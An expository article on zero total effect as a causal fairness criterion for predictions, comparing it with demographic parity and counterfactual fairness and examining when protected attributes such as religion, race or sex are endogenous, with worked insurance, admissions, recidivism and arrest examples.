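# Zero Total Effect as a Fairness Criterion for Predictions, and Its Limits When the Protected Attribute Is Endogenous

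## Causal graphs, interventions and group fairness

Zero total effect is a fairness criterion for predictions about people. A prediction meets it if changing a person's protected attribute (religion, sex or race, for example) by outside intervention would not change the distribution of predictions. Computer scientists and statisticians have proposed several such causal criteria since the late 2010s, as alternatives to criteria that only compare the predictions different groups receive. The causal criterion and the group comparison often agree, but they can disagree when the protected attribute itself has causes.

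An insurer might predict car accidents to set premiums but not want a customer's religion to affect what they pay. In *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019) suppose that personality, which the insurer cannot observe, influences both a person's religion and their driving, while religion itself does not influence driving. If the insurer predicts accidents from past traffic tickets alone, and cautious people are more likely to belong to one religion than to another, members of that religion will have fewer tickets and pay less. Premiums then differ by religion, even though changing a customer's religion while keeping their personality and driving record the same would not change their premium.

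Whether the insurer has achieved its aim depends on what "affect" means. Causal inference, the study of the consequences of interventions, gives the word a precise meaning. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) is a longer introduction for readers who know some statistics.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly causes the second. Write A for the protected attribute (religion), C for personality, T for tickets, R for the insurer's prediction and Y for the true outcome, an accident or none. The insurer's graph is then:

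A ← C → T → R  
C → Y

No chain of arrows may lead from a variable back to itself, which is why the graph is called a directed acyclic graph. C is a parent of A, T and Y because an arrow runs directly from C to each of them. A variable's descendants are those that can be reached from it by following the arrows forwards, so R is a descendant of C, and C is an ancestor of R. A root is a variable without ancestors, and personality is the only root in the insurer's graph.

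Whether one variable is a direct cause of another depends on which variables the modeller includes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), a direct cause in a small graph may no longer be direct when the modeller adds the steps in between.

A graph's assumptions lie mostly in its missing arrows. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, explain that an arrow only allows for an influence, which may be zero, whereas a missing arrow rules one out. The strong assumption in the insurer's graph is therefore the missing arrow from religion to tickets. This assumption would be false if a religion forbade alcohol and its members drank less and drove better as a result. Drinking habits would then be a mediator, a variable M on a forward path from A to R or Y, in this case the path A → M → T → R. Personality, by contrast, is a common cause (or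 confounder) of religion and the prediction, because it affects both.

A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Dependence can travel along a path against the arrows as well as with them, so religion can help predict premiums without influencing them. Conditioning on a variable means comparing only people who share its value. Conditioning on a mediator or a common cause blocks dependence along the path through it. For example, among people with the same personality, knowing their religion does not help predict their tickets.

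A collider, by contrast, is a common effect of its two neighbours on a path, and it keeps the path closed unless we condition on it or one of its descendants. Suppose the insurer accepts only people who belong to a certain religious association or have a clean driving record. All customers outside the association then have clean records, so religion predicts tickets among customers even if the two are unrelated in the population. A dataset of existing customers is already conditioned on acceptance, so a graph drawn for the whole population can be misleading about dependence in that dataset.

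If every path between two variables is closed, the variables are independent. This follows from the Markov condition, the assumption that the joint probability of all the variables splits into one factor for each variable given its parents:

P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = P(V₁ | parents of V₁) × … × P(Vₙ | parents of Vₙ)

Conversely, an open path usually implies dependence, but not always, because the effects along different paths can cancel. In an example adapted from Baer and colleagues, let M₁ = 3A + noise, M₂ = 2A + noise and R = −2M₁ + 3M₂. Raising A by one unit lowers R by 6 through M₁ and raises it by 6 through M₂, so R is independent of A despite the two open paths. Exact cancellation is unlikely to arise by chance, but the designer of a fair prediction may well engineer it.

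A backdoor path from A to R is a path that begins with an arrow into A, such as A ← C → T → R. Statisticians call the dependence it produces spurious, meaning only that it does not come from A causing R. A spurious dependence can be fair or unfair.

### Seeing and setting

Observing A = a selects the people who have that value, while setting A = a gives people that value regardless of what they would otherwise have had. *Regression and Causation* (Chen and Pearl, 2013) illustrates the difference with pay. The expected performance of an employee who earns a given salary differs from the expected performance if management sets someone's salary at that level. Good performers may have earned their high pay through their work, and giving someone else a raise does not make that person a good performer.

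Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory, writes do(A = a) for setting. Its formal definition uses a structural causal model, a list of equations that compute each variable from its parents and from background factors outside the graph. For the insurer the list is:

C ← f_C(U_C)  
A ← f_A(C, U_A)  
T ← f_T(C, U_T)  
R ← f_R(T)  
Y ← f_Y(C, U_Y)

The U terms stand for everything else that affects each variable. In the definition that Plečko and Bareinboim adopt, the intervention do(A = a) replaces the equation for A with A ← a and leaves every other equation and the probability distribution of the background factors unchanged. On the graph, the intervention deletes every arrow into A and keeps every arrow out of it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, somebody sets the flame of a gas grill by pouring in kerosene and lighting it with a match,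 so the flame no longer depends on the gas knob. The new flame changes how the meat cooks but doesn't move the knob, because an intervention on a variable can affect only that variable's descendants.

In the insurer's model, seeing and setting differ in a single term. Summing over the possible personalities c gives:

P(R = r | A = a) = Σ P(R = r | C = c) × P(C = c | A = a)  
P(R = r | do(A = a)) = Σ P(R = r | C = c) × P(C = c)

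Setting someone's religion by intervention does not change the probability that they have a given personality, although learning their religion does. Under do(A = a), the right-hand side does not depend on a. The distribution of premiums is therefore the same whichever religion is set, so the total effect, which compares these settings, is zero. If religion were a root of the graph, there would be no arrows to delete, and in an unselected sample observing religion and setting it would give the same distribution.

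An ideal randomised experiment physically replaces the usual causes of A with something like a coin toss. Nobody can run such an experiment on religion or race, so claims about do(A = a) for these attributes rest on the graph as well as on data, and a critic who rejects the graph can reject the claims.

### Three meanings of "endogenous"

The word for an attribute with causes is "endogenous", and writers use it in three ways that are easy to confuse.

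In Pearl's structural models, the endogenous variables are those that the model's equations determine, and the exogenous variables are the background factors U. Every protected attribute in a causal graph is endogenous in this sense. In their model of student admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, Plečko and Bareinboim list gender as endogenous even though they generate it by the equivalent of a coin toss.

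Baer and colleagues instead call the roots of the graph exogenous, and point out that an endogenous attribute may have backdoor paths to the prediction or the outcome. From here on, "endogenous" describes an attribute with causes in the graph that also reach the outcome or the prediction along a path that does not pass through the attribute. If the causes of A reach R only through A, there is no backdoor path from A to R, and R has the same distribution whether we observe a value of A or set A to that value, just as it does when A is a root.

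In economics, an explanatory variable in a regression is endogenous if it is correlated with the error term, which collects the influences on the outcome that the regression leaves out. *Let's Take the Bias Out of Econometrics* (Qin, 2016) quotes two textbooks on the term's history. Stock and Watson trace it to models with several equations, in which an exogenous variable was one determined outside the model, and Wooldridge warns readers not to rely too heavily on what "endogenous" means in other branches of economics. An omitted common cause produces the correlation, but measurement error or sample selection can also produce it, even if the attribute has no cause in the graph. Whether a variable is endogenous can also depend on what else the regression includes. Adding a good measure of personality to a regression of accidents on religion would remove the correlation, though the arrow from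 personality to religion would remain in the graph.

| Meaning of "endogenous" | Religion in the insurer's graph | Gender in the Berkeley model |
|---|---|---|
| Determined by the model's equations (Pearl) | Yes | Yes |
| Has causes that also reach the outcome or prediction by another route (the sense used from here on) | Yes | No |
| Correlated with the error term (econometrics) | Yes, if the regression omits personality | No |

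The graphical and econometric senses of exogeneity are closely related. Pearl (2010), in *Exogeneity Revisited*, argues that a strong form of the economists' exogeneity amounts to the absence of confounding through backdoor paths, and tests for it by checking whether P(Y | do(A = a)) = P(Y | A = a). Chen and Pearl add that independence between A and the error term guarantees this equality, but that the equality can also hold without independence if the influences of factors in the error term cancel out.

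### Demographic parity and separation

Group criteria need no graph. Demographic parity is the requirement that R be statistically independent of A. For a yes-or-no prediction this means

P(R = 1 | A = a) = P(R = 1 | A = a′)

for every pair of groups a and a′. The difference between the two sides is the observed gap. When R is a number, such as a premium, full independence covers the whole distribution, and a weaker version requires only equal averages. The insurer's predictions violate demographic parity because the backdoor path through personality is open, and so would any other prediction that made real use of tickets.

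Separation requires R to be independent of A given Y. Among drivers who go on to have an accident, predictions must have the same distribution for every religion, and the same must hold among drivers who do not. The insurer's prediction also fails separation, because conditioning on accidents does not block the path from religion through personality to tickets.

Demographic parity is easy to check because it involves only A and R, but very different conduct can produce the same gap. Plečko and Bareinboim show this with two models of the Berkeley admissions, where men's admission rate exceeded women's by 14 percentage points. In one model, being male raises the chance of applying to a science department from 0.5 to 0.7, applying there raises the chance of admission by 0.7, and the admission decision ignores gender, so the gap is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. In the other model, the decision ignores the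 department and adds 0.14 to men's chances. The total effect is also the same in both models, because gender is a root in each and the whole gap is causal. It does distinguish both models from the insurer's case, where the gap comes entirely from back-door paths.

Moritz Hardt and colleagues, whom Baer and colleagues quote, raised two other objections to demographic parity. It allows a decision-maker to choose qualified applicants in one group and random applicants in another, as long as the acceptance rates match. It also reduces accuracy whenever the true outcome is correlated with the protected attribute.

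### The standard fairness model

Drawing every arrow among the variables of a real dataset is hard, and often nobody knows enough to do it. Plečko and Bareinboim offer a template, the standard fairness model, that requires only a sorting of the variables into groups: the attribute A, common causes C, mediators M and the outcome Y. Its arrows are:

A ↔ C (dashed)  
A → M, C → M  
A → Y, C → Y, M → Y

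The dashed double-headed arrow means that A and C may share causes that the graph omits. A variable belongs in C if A does not influence it, and in M if A may influence it. Either group can be empty, and the template does not specify how variables within a group affect one another, so it covers many detailed graphs. It assumes that no hidden common causes connect the groups, apart from those the dashed arrow represents. To study a prediction, one replaces Y with R.

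The template fits COMPAS, a risk score for reoffending used by courts in Broward County, Florida. A is race, C contains age and gender, and M contains juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge. Plečko and Bareinboim report that non-white defendants were 9 percentage points more likely to receive a high-risk classification. Part of that gap may come from the association of race with age, which the dashed arrow represents, and part from race itself, either directly or through criminal records.

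The insurer's case fits the template less well. Tickets belong in C because religion does not influence them, M is empty, and unobserved personality accounts for the dashed arrow. But personality also affects accidents in ways that tickets do not capture, so it is a hidden common cause of A and Y, which the template does not allow. This problem does not arise for the prediction R, which depends only on tickets. An analyst who knows exactly what goes into a prediction can therefore be more confident in causal claims about R than about Y.

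Sorting the variables takes judgement, and different choices can change the results. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, built a tool around the template and tried it on US census data about gender and income. With education in C and weekly working hours in M, the gap between men and women looked mostly causal, with the direct arrow alone accounting for about 16 of 19 percentage points. With relationship status and native country in C, and hours and occupation in M, the total effect was only 3 percent of the gap. Relationship status was responsible for nearly all of the change. Its categories in these data include "husband" and "wife", so it partly records gender and is hard to defend as a variable that gender does not influence.

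## What zero total effect requires of a prediction

In symbols, a protected attribute A has zero total effect on a prediction R if:

P(R = r | do(A = a)) = P(R = r | do(A = a′))

This must hold for every possible prediction r and every pair of values a and a′. A weaker version requires only equal averages:

E[R | do(A = a)] = E[R | do(A = a′)]

The two versions are equivalent for a yes-or-no prediction, because the average is the share of people who get a yes. They can differ for premiums. Suppose everyone would pay $500 if we set their religion to one value, but half would pay $300 and half $700 if we set it to another. The average premium is $500 in both cases, but the distributions differ, so only the weaker version holds.

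Estimates from data are rarely exactly zero, so applying the criterion requires a tolerance. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, accept a prediction if the two probabilities differ by at most a chosen amount, ε.

The simplest way to meet the criterion is to use only variables that A does not influence, as the insurer does by relying on tickets alone.

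### Predictions and outcomes

The criterion restricts only the prediction R, not the outcome Y. An insurer that charged everyone the same premium would satisfy it even if religion affected accidents.

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) value this separation because outcomes can reflect injustice. In one of their examples, some employers are prejudiced against a racial group, so its members are more often out of work. Unemployment affects whether they repay loans, so race affects default. A lender who could foresee every default would reproduce that effect in the prediction R. A perfectly accurate prediction therefore violates the criterion whenever A has a total effect on Y.

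A prediction can also depend on A when the outcome does not. In another of the paper's examples, members of one race are more likely to drive red cars, and so are aggressive drivers of every race. Aggressive driving causes accidents, but race does not. If an insurer predicts accidents from the colour of the car alone, it will charge members of that race more, and race will have a total effect on R despite having none on Y. Leaving A out of the inputs therefore does not guarantee that its total effect on R is zero.

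A fair prediction also does not remove the effect of A on Y. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) would ideally like that effect to disappear as well. They believe fair predictions will contribute to this in the long run but do not claim to model how.

### Where the criterion came from

The criterion has no single inventor, and its early versions set different variables. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, already call the total effect a common fairness criterion, citing *Measuring Racial Discrimination*, a 2004 US National Research Council report. They describe the total effect as the difference in outcome when somebody physically controls the attribute, usually by randomising it. They class it with demographic parity as a measure of equal outcomes rather than equal treatment, and criticise it for missing differences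 that arise through backdoor paths.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) uses the same equation but sets a proxy instead of A. A proxy here is a variable that A influences and that should not affect the prediction, such as a person's name or the language they speak at home. The paper's reason is that interventions on race or gender are hard even to imagine, whereas an experimenter can change the name on a job application. The paper also gives the weaker version for averages.

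Setting a proxy and setting A can give different answers. In an example adapted from theirs, race affects an applicant's interview score both through their name and in other ways:

score = 2 × race + 3 × name + noise

Race and name are each coded 0 or 1. If an employer uses R = score − 3 × name, changing only the name leaves R the same, but changing the applicant's race would still change R by 2.

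A second definition by Kilbertus and colleagues forbids every directed path from A to R, except those that pass through a variable whose influence the analyst accepts. If the analyst accepts no such variable, Kilbertus and colleagues call this a "causal analog of demographic parity". It guarantees zero total effect but is stricter, because it also forbids paths whose effects cancel each other out.

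Loftus and colleagues wrote the equation with A itself and credited it to Kilbertus and colleagues, whose definition sets a proxy instead. Loftus and the same three coauthors had written down the equation a year earlier in *Counterfactual Fairness*, where they rejected it as too weak. Baer and colleagues later recommended it for cases where the attribute is endogenous. Under their version, the insurer may freely use tickets, or even infer a customer's personality and use that.

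Zuo and colleagues use a more general criterion from Salimi and colleagues (2019). The analyst can declare some mediators admissible, as a construction company might do with physical strength when hiring. The analyst then compares predictions under different values of A while a further intervention holds the admissible mediators fixed. With no admissible mediators, the criterion is zero total effect.

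### When the attribute is a root

If A is a root of the graph and the sample is unselected, zero total effect is the same requirement as demographic parity. The proof uses the Markov condition. Let V₁, …, Vₖ be all the variables other than A, including R. Since A has no parents, the joint probability is:

P(a, v₁, …, vₖ) = P(a) × P(v₁ | parents of V₁) × … × P(vₖ | parents of Vₖ)

To observe A = a, we divide by P(a), which leaves the product of the other factors. To set A = a, we delete the equation for A, which removes the factor P(a) and again leaves the others as they were. The two products are identical. Adding them up over every variable except R gives:

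P(R = r | do(A = a)) = P(R = r | A = a)

If every value of A occurs in the population, the left side is therefore the same for all values of A exactly when the right side is.

The proof fails if A has a parent C that also influences R, as personality does in the insurer's case. The factor for A is then P(a | c), and dividing it by P(a) leaves the ratio P(a | c) / P(a), which varies with c.

For a root attribute, the objections that Hardt and colleagues raised to demographic parity therefore apply to the causal criterion too.

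The condition about the sample matters even when A is a root. Loftus and colleagues describe police who stop people partly because of their race and partly because of some unrecorded characteristic that also makes drug possession more likely. Race has no effect on possession. But among people who were stopped, those of the race the police are less inclined to stop are more likely to have the unrecorded characteristic, so drug possession differs by race in the police data. We cannot tell from the data alone whether this is the situation or whether race does affect possession. Race would have zero total effect on a risk score that relied on the characteristic, but the score would still violate demographic parity among the people stopped.

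### Effects that cancel between people

The total effect compares whole populations, so opposite effects on different people can cancel. Loftus and colleagues give an extreme example in which R depends on A and a background characteristic U. Both are 0 or 1, and half the population has each value of U. The predictions are:

| | R if we set A = 0 | R if we set A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| People with U = 0 | 1 | 0 |
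| People with U = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of everyone with R = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The total effect is zero, yet every person would get the opposite prediction if their attribute were different. For example, U might indicate whether a customer lives in the city or the countryside. The insurer would add a surcharge for members of a certain religion in the city and for nonmembers in the countryside. If religion is a root and independent of where people live, the two religious groups also pay the surcharge at equal rates, so checking for demographic parity would not reveal the problem either.

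An auditor who examined city and country customers separately would find effects of 1 and −1. If U were hidden, however, even an ideal experiment that randomised religion would show only a rate of one half for each value of A, because no one appears in the data with both values. When the prediction comes from a known formula, the auditor can enter the same record twice with different values of A. This test reveals a reversal along the direct arrow from A to R, but misses one that works through a mediator, because the record keeps the mediator's old value.

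Kusner and colleagues consider this possibility enough to reject the criterion. They argue that society should not be satisfied with a guarantee that allows strong discrimination against half the population and in favour of the other half. They also point out that calling such an exact balance unlikely is itself a claim about what would have happened to individuals, so this objection still relies on counterfactuals.

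The weaker criterion has the advantage of needing fewer assumptions. An experiment could in principle reveal the distribution of R under each setting of A, whereas many sets of equations fit the same experimental results but imply different effects on individuals. Kusner and colleagues accept that such equations generally cannot be falsified and treat them as provisional conjectures. The advantage is smaller for religion or race than for a drug, since nobody can randomise them, but the total effect still requires fewer assumptions.

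### Effects that cancel between paths

Effects can also cancel within a single person, as in the earlier linear example with two mediators. An indirect effect can likewise offset a direct effect of any size.

Zhang and Bareinboim simulated a case with yes-or-no variables. A simplified version keeps the essential part:

M ← A  
R ← A ⊕ M ⊕ U

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. U is 1 for 90 percent of people. Because M always equals A, the two cancel and R equals U, so 90 percent of people get a yes whichever value of A we set. But if we change A from 0 to 1 in the formula for R and keep M at its old value, the share falls from 90 to 10 percent, a direct effect of −0.8. Changing M alone produces the same drop.

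Their full simulation adds a common cause C and a hidden variable that influences A, C, M and R. A is therefore not a root there, though it is in the simplified version, and the cancellation is the same. From 5,000 samples they estimated:

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Observed gap | 0.0088 |
| Total effect | −0.0062 |
| Direct effect | −0.8106 |
| Indirect effect | −0.7965 |

It may seem odd that two large negative effects combine to almost nothing. The explanation lies in a sign convention. In the formula that Zhang and Bareinboim derive, the total is the direct effect of changing A from 0 to 1 *minus* the indirect effect of the reverse change, from 1 to 0. (Strictly, the formula gives the effect among people who in fact have A = 0, which in this model equals the total effect.) With the exact values:

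−0.8 − (−0.8) = 0

Changing A in the formula for R first lowers the share of yeses from 90 to 10 percent. Letting M respond to the change then raises it from 10 to 90 percent, a change of +0.8. The formula for the total effect treats this second step in reverse, as a fall from 90 to 10 percent, so it subtracts that fall.

Unlike in the surcharge example, A leaves no individual worse off here, since each person's prediction equals their own U. The objection therefore has to be about procedure, namely that the decision rule uses the protected attribute. Zhang and Bareinboim connect this to the legal idea of disparate treatment, which prohibits using the attribute in the decision process even if the results are equal.

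Yet cancellation is sometimes exactly what a designer wants. In the red-car example, let M measure how likely someone is to choose a red car and U how aggressively they drive, with M = 2A + U and Y = 5U. If the insurer fits a regression of accidents on both M and A, it gets:

R = 5M − 10A = 5U

Race has a direct effect of −10 on the prediction and an indirect effect of +10 through car choice. By using race, the insurer cancels the indirect effect and bases premiums on aggressive driving alone. Kusner and colleagues prove a general version of this result and consider the prediction fair, but a test for direct effects would flag it. Zero total effect is compatible with both assessments, so anyone who cares about how the decision uses A has to examine the paths separately.

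### The relation to counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues propose counterfactual fairness instead. Write R(a) for the prediction a person would have received had their attribute been a. For people who in fact have attribute g and features c and m, the criterion requires that

P(R(a) = r | A = g, C = c, M = m) = P(R = r | A = g, C = c, M = m)

for every r and every alternative value a. The right side describes the predictions these people actually receive, and the left side describes what the same people would have received.

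Working out the left side takes three steps. Suppose M = A + U, the prediction is R = U, and a person has A = 1 and M = 5. We first infer that U = 4, then set A to 0, and finally recompute everything that depends on A. M falls to 4, but R stays at 4 because U does not change, so the prediction satisfies the criterion.

Kusner and colleagues show that setting A and then comparing people with the same features cannot replace a counterfactual comparison when A influences the features. If we set everyone's A to 1, people with M = 5 have U = 4. If we set it to 0, people with M = 5 have U = 5. These are different sets of people, so their predictions differ even though no individual's prediction depends on A.

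Counterfactual fairness implies zero total effect, and we can show this by averaging twice. Within group g, averaging both sides of the definition over the features gives:

P(R(a) = r | A = g) = P(R = r | A = g)

So if we set the attribute of everyone in the group to a, the distribution of their predictions does not change. Averaging over the groups, weighted by their size, gives:

P(R = r | do(A = a)) = Σ P(R = r | A = g) × P(A = g) = P(R = r)

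The result no longer depends on a, so the total effect is zero. If A is also a root in an unselected population, demographic parity follows. Researchers dispute how closely counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are related.

The converse fails because each round of averaging can hide effects of A. Averaging over features hides the effect in the surcharge example. A city customer who belongs to the religion certainly pays the surcharge and certainly would not have paid it as a non-member, which violates counterfactual fairness if the record includes where they live. Averaging over groups can hide opposite effects in the groups, but only if A is endogenous.

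The phrase "if the record includes where they live" matters because, if U were missing from the record and entered the prediction only as unexplained randomness, the chance of a surcharge would be one half on both sides of the definition. The prediction would then count as counterfactually fair even though everyone's result would flip. Kusner and colleagues mention a stricter version that excludes this by requiring R(a) and R(a′) to be equal with probability one, but they prefer the original, partly because it is unclear whether adding independent random noise to a prediction is unfair. The two versions agree when a prediction follows a fixed formula from recorded features, because the record then determines the person's actual prediction.

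*PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) places these criteria in one family, whose members differ in which people and which causal paths they cover. Zero total effect covers the whole population and all directed paths. Counterfactual fairness also covers all directed paths, but applies separately to each group of people who share the same attribute value and features. A path-specific effect counts only the influence along chosen paths, such as the one from gender to admission that does not pass through choice of department. A controlled direct effect compares values of A while an intervention holds chosen mediators fixed. Baer and colleagues use it for a college that accepts the influence of race through test scores but not through socioeconomic status.

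Baer and colleagues describe zero total effect as a "special case" of counterfactual fairness. In the usual logical sense, counterfactual fairness is the special case, since a prediction can have zero total effect without being counterfactually fair. The description makes more sense within the family of Wu and colleagues, where conditioning on nothing gives the total effect. The original definition of counterfactual fairness always conditions on the person's actual attribute, so when there are no other features, it requires a zero effect within each group. This is equivalent to zero total effect if A is a root but can be stricter if A is endogenous. The distinction makes no difference in the insurer's own case, because religion does not influence tickets and no customer's premium would change.

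Baer and colleagues also remark that Kusner and colleagues do not explicitly consider endogenous attributes. This is only partly right. Kusner and colleagues assume at one point that demographic attributes and outcomes have no common causes, but they also discuss protected attributes that have an unprotected parent. They conclude that counterfactual fairness allows a prediction to use the parent. If that seems wrong, they say, the problem is with the list of protected attributes. For example, a mother's race is a cause of her child's race, so anyone who protects the child's race should also protect the mother's.

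## How to tell whether a protected attribute is endogenous

A word like "race" can name an endogenous attribute in one application but not in another, so the classification starts with a definition:

1. Decide what A means and when a person acquires it.
2. List everything that could have influenced A by then.
3. For each cause, look for a path to R or Y that does not pass through A.
4. Ask how people entered the data.

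If we find no such path in step 3, we can treat A as a root in the population. In step 4, we check whether we can also treat it as a root in the dataset.

### What the attribute means

Race has at least four meanings in applications. For each one, the last column gives a possible cause of race that could also affect a loan decision other than through race.

| Meaning of race | When a person acquires it | Possible common cause |
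|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | At birth | Family history, through inherited wealth |
| Self-identification | Over a lifetime | The neighbourhood of childhood, through schooling |
| Entry in a record | When somebody fills in the form | Ancestry, through discrimination in pay |
| A loan officer's perception | At the interview | The applicant's address |

The meanings often disagree for the same person. In *Self-identified Race and Ethnicity and How this is Perceived*, a study of people in prison, 30 percent said that others perceive their race differently from how they identify. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* finds that race or ethnicity differs between health records and US Census Bureau data for 8 percent of people.

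### Finding the causes

The order of events rules out many causal arrows into a protected attribute. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) analyses COMPAS, a risk score for reoffending, and assumes that neither the current charge nor prior offences influence a defendant's age, sex or race, because the defendant had those attributes first. This assumption is safe for race at birth but less safe for race as recorded by an officer, who may already know about the prior offences.

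An attribute that comes before the other variables can still be endogenous, because something even earlier may have influenced both the attribute and what followed. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* points out that a family's socioeconomic position when a child is born may confound the effect of race because of earlier social history. The child's own socioeconomic position in adulthood is more plausibly a mediator.

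We can partly test for endogeneity with data. If A is a root attribute and the sample is unselected, A is independent of everything it does not influence. So if A predicts something it cannot have caused, such as the education of a person's grandparents, either the two share a cause or selection has connected them. Passing this test is only weak evidence that A is exogenous, because a common cause may be unrecorded, like the personality of the insurer's customers.

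Step 3 can give different answers for R and Y. If an insurer charges everyone the same premium, there is no path from personality to R, even though personality still affects both religion and accidents. For R, the analyst only has to check whether a cause of A influences one of the formula's inputs. When nobody knows, it is safer to treat A as endogenous, because calling it a root assumes that a set of arrows is missing.

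### Six attributes

An adult's religion is usually endogenous, as in the insurer's case, where personality influences both religion and driving. Defining A as the religion a person was raised in rules out the adult's personality as a cause of A, but the region where the family lived may still influence both A and, through the local roads, accidents.

*A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025) gives marital status as an example of an endogenous attribute because it depends on gender, as there are more widows than widowers. The paper uses "endogenous" to mean only that the attribute has a cause. Marital status is also endogenous in the stricter sense used here if gender affects a loan decision other than through marital status, for instance through pay. Income may influence whether somebody marries, and marriage may affect later income. The paper treats income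 and work experience as effects.

*On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) gives a hypothetical hiring example in which the protected attribute is political belief. Richer candidates tend to be more conservative, and they also attend more reputable universities, which helps them get hired. Socioeconomic status is therefore a common cause of both political belief and hiring, so conservatives would be hired more often even if candidates' beliefs didn't affect the decision.

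Whether a disability is endogenous depends on how it arose. Dangerous manual work can cause an injury and also pay badly, which makes the resulting disability endogenous for a loan decision. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) remark in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* that nothing could be said to cause many disabilities, which may be true of those that result from a random genetic mutation. A dataset with a single yes-or-no column for disability mixes the two kinds, so an analyst should treat the column as endogenous.

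Sex at birth comes closest to being a root. Fawkes and colleagues liken the general population to a large randomised trial of birth sex, though they call this an approximation. Sex as it appears in a photograph is different. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, argue that in images "sex" means visible characteristics such as a beard, which go together with hair length but do not cause it. One way to draw this is:

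beard ← sex at birth → hair length → R

Looking male is then endogenous, even though sex at birth is a root of the causal graph. Jung and colleagues edited photographs to change each person's apparent sex, then tested whether classifiers changed their predictions of blond hair. One training method cut the share of predictions that changed after the edit from 10.3 to 2.5 percent, but the largest gap in predictions between men and women with the same true hair colour grew from 47 to 51 percentage points. Reliance on hair length would explain this, although the experiment does not rule out other features.

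Race is the most disputed case. A person's race plausibly precedes their own career, but not the social position of the household they were born into. Some researchers nevertheless hold that race precedes measured social position, and so treat differences in social position as effects of race. Fawkes and colleagues note that in the United States the race a child is born into correlates with the family's education, socioeconomic status and neighbourhood, which affect almost everything that researchers measure later. They therefore do not treat race at birth as randomised, even in the whole population. Protecting the parents' race as well, as Kusner and colleagues suggest, does not solve the problem, because the parents' race correlates with the same features one generation earlier.

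### Evidence that recorded identity changes

A self-reported attribute can change after birth, so it has more possible causes. *The stability of ethnic identity in England and Wales 2001–2011* links the answers that the same people gave in two censuses ten years apart. Of these people, 97.8 percent chose the same one of nine broad groups both times. The figure was 99.2 percent for people who first answered White, 88.0 percent for Indian, 68.6 percent for mixed and 12.1 percent for "other". In the United States, 6.1 percent of respondents, or about 9.8 million people, reported a different race in 2010 than in 2000, according to *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research*.

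Much of this may reflect how the surveys are conducted. In Britain's Labour Force Survey, the same people answered the question twice within a year, first in person and then by telephone, and 97.5 percent stayed in the same group. Their answers were no more stable than those in the censuses were over ten years. Similarly, *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* found that 5.1 percent of 270,230 Americans had different entries in two Census Bureau sources from 2019 to 2022.

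Some evidence suggests that reported race also depends on circumstances. *Changing self-identification among immigrants in the United States* cites research in which 12 percent of adolescents reported different racial identities at home and at school. It also describes work by the sociologists Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner, who used a long-running survey of young Americans to argue that both self-identification and interviewers' classifications of race can change. Critics replied that changes are less common than Saperstein and Penner claimed, and attributed the overestimate to the interviewers' limited exposure to ethnic diversity and the lack of survey weights.

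These figures show that people's answers change, but not that any particular cause of those changes also affects a prediction. Recorded race would be endogenous if, for example, moving house made people more likely to report a different race and a lender's formula used their address. Incentives could also make it endogenous. If a university reserved places for one group, ambitious applicants who could plausibly claim membership might be more likely to do so, and ambition also affects grades. Random clerical errors would not add a backdoor path.

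### Selection into the data

Selection can tie even a root attribute to other causes, as in the earlier example of police stops. Suppose a city has two districts, each with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and police patrol one of them more heavily. Arrests are as follows:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily patrolled district | 120 (12%) | 30 (3%) |
| Other district | 100 (10%) | 10 (1%) |
| Share of those arrested who live in the heavily patrolled district | 55% | 75% |

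Half of the women and half of the men in the city live in the heavily patrolled district. Among arrested people, women are more likely than men to live there, because few women are arrested where there are no extra patrols. A risk score that adds points for living there will therefore be higher on average for arrested women than for arrested men, even though changing someone's sex would not change where they live.

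With S for being arrested and D for the district, the path is:

A → S ← D → R

S is a collider, and looking only at arrest records opens the path. As with a backdoor path, A and R become dependent although A does not cause R. But this path begins with an arrow out of A, so the intervention do(A = a) does not cut it. If we made everyone in the city female from birth and the police then made arrests, 75 percent of those arrested would live in the heavily patrolled district, compared with 55 percent if we made everyone male.

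The analyst must therefore say whose predictions to compare. The total effect of sex on the score is zero for all residents, and also for the people whom the police actually arrested. The scores differ only when each setting of A comes with its own set of arrests. The analyst may also need information from outside the dataset. An unselected sample shows how common each value of a recorded common cause is in the population, but arrest records do not show how many people live in each district, so those numbers would have to come from a census.

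Selection does not always create dependence. If heavy patrols in one of two otherwise identical districts doubled the arrest rate of both sexes, two thirds of arrested men and two thirds of arrested women would come from that district, so sex and district would remain independent among those arrested. Fawkes and colleagues doubt that anyone could argue for such an exact balance in practice, and they rule it out for one popular dataset.

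That dataset, Adult, contains people from the 1994 US census who met conditions such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100 a year. Women entered it at about 0.475 times the rate of men, and any woman in the census who met the conditions had a probability of 1 of entering. For sex to be as good as randomised in these data, her probability of entering had she been born male would have to be 1/0.475, or about 2.1. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so an analyst cannot treat sex in Adult as randomised, even if sex is randomised at birth.

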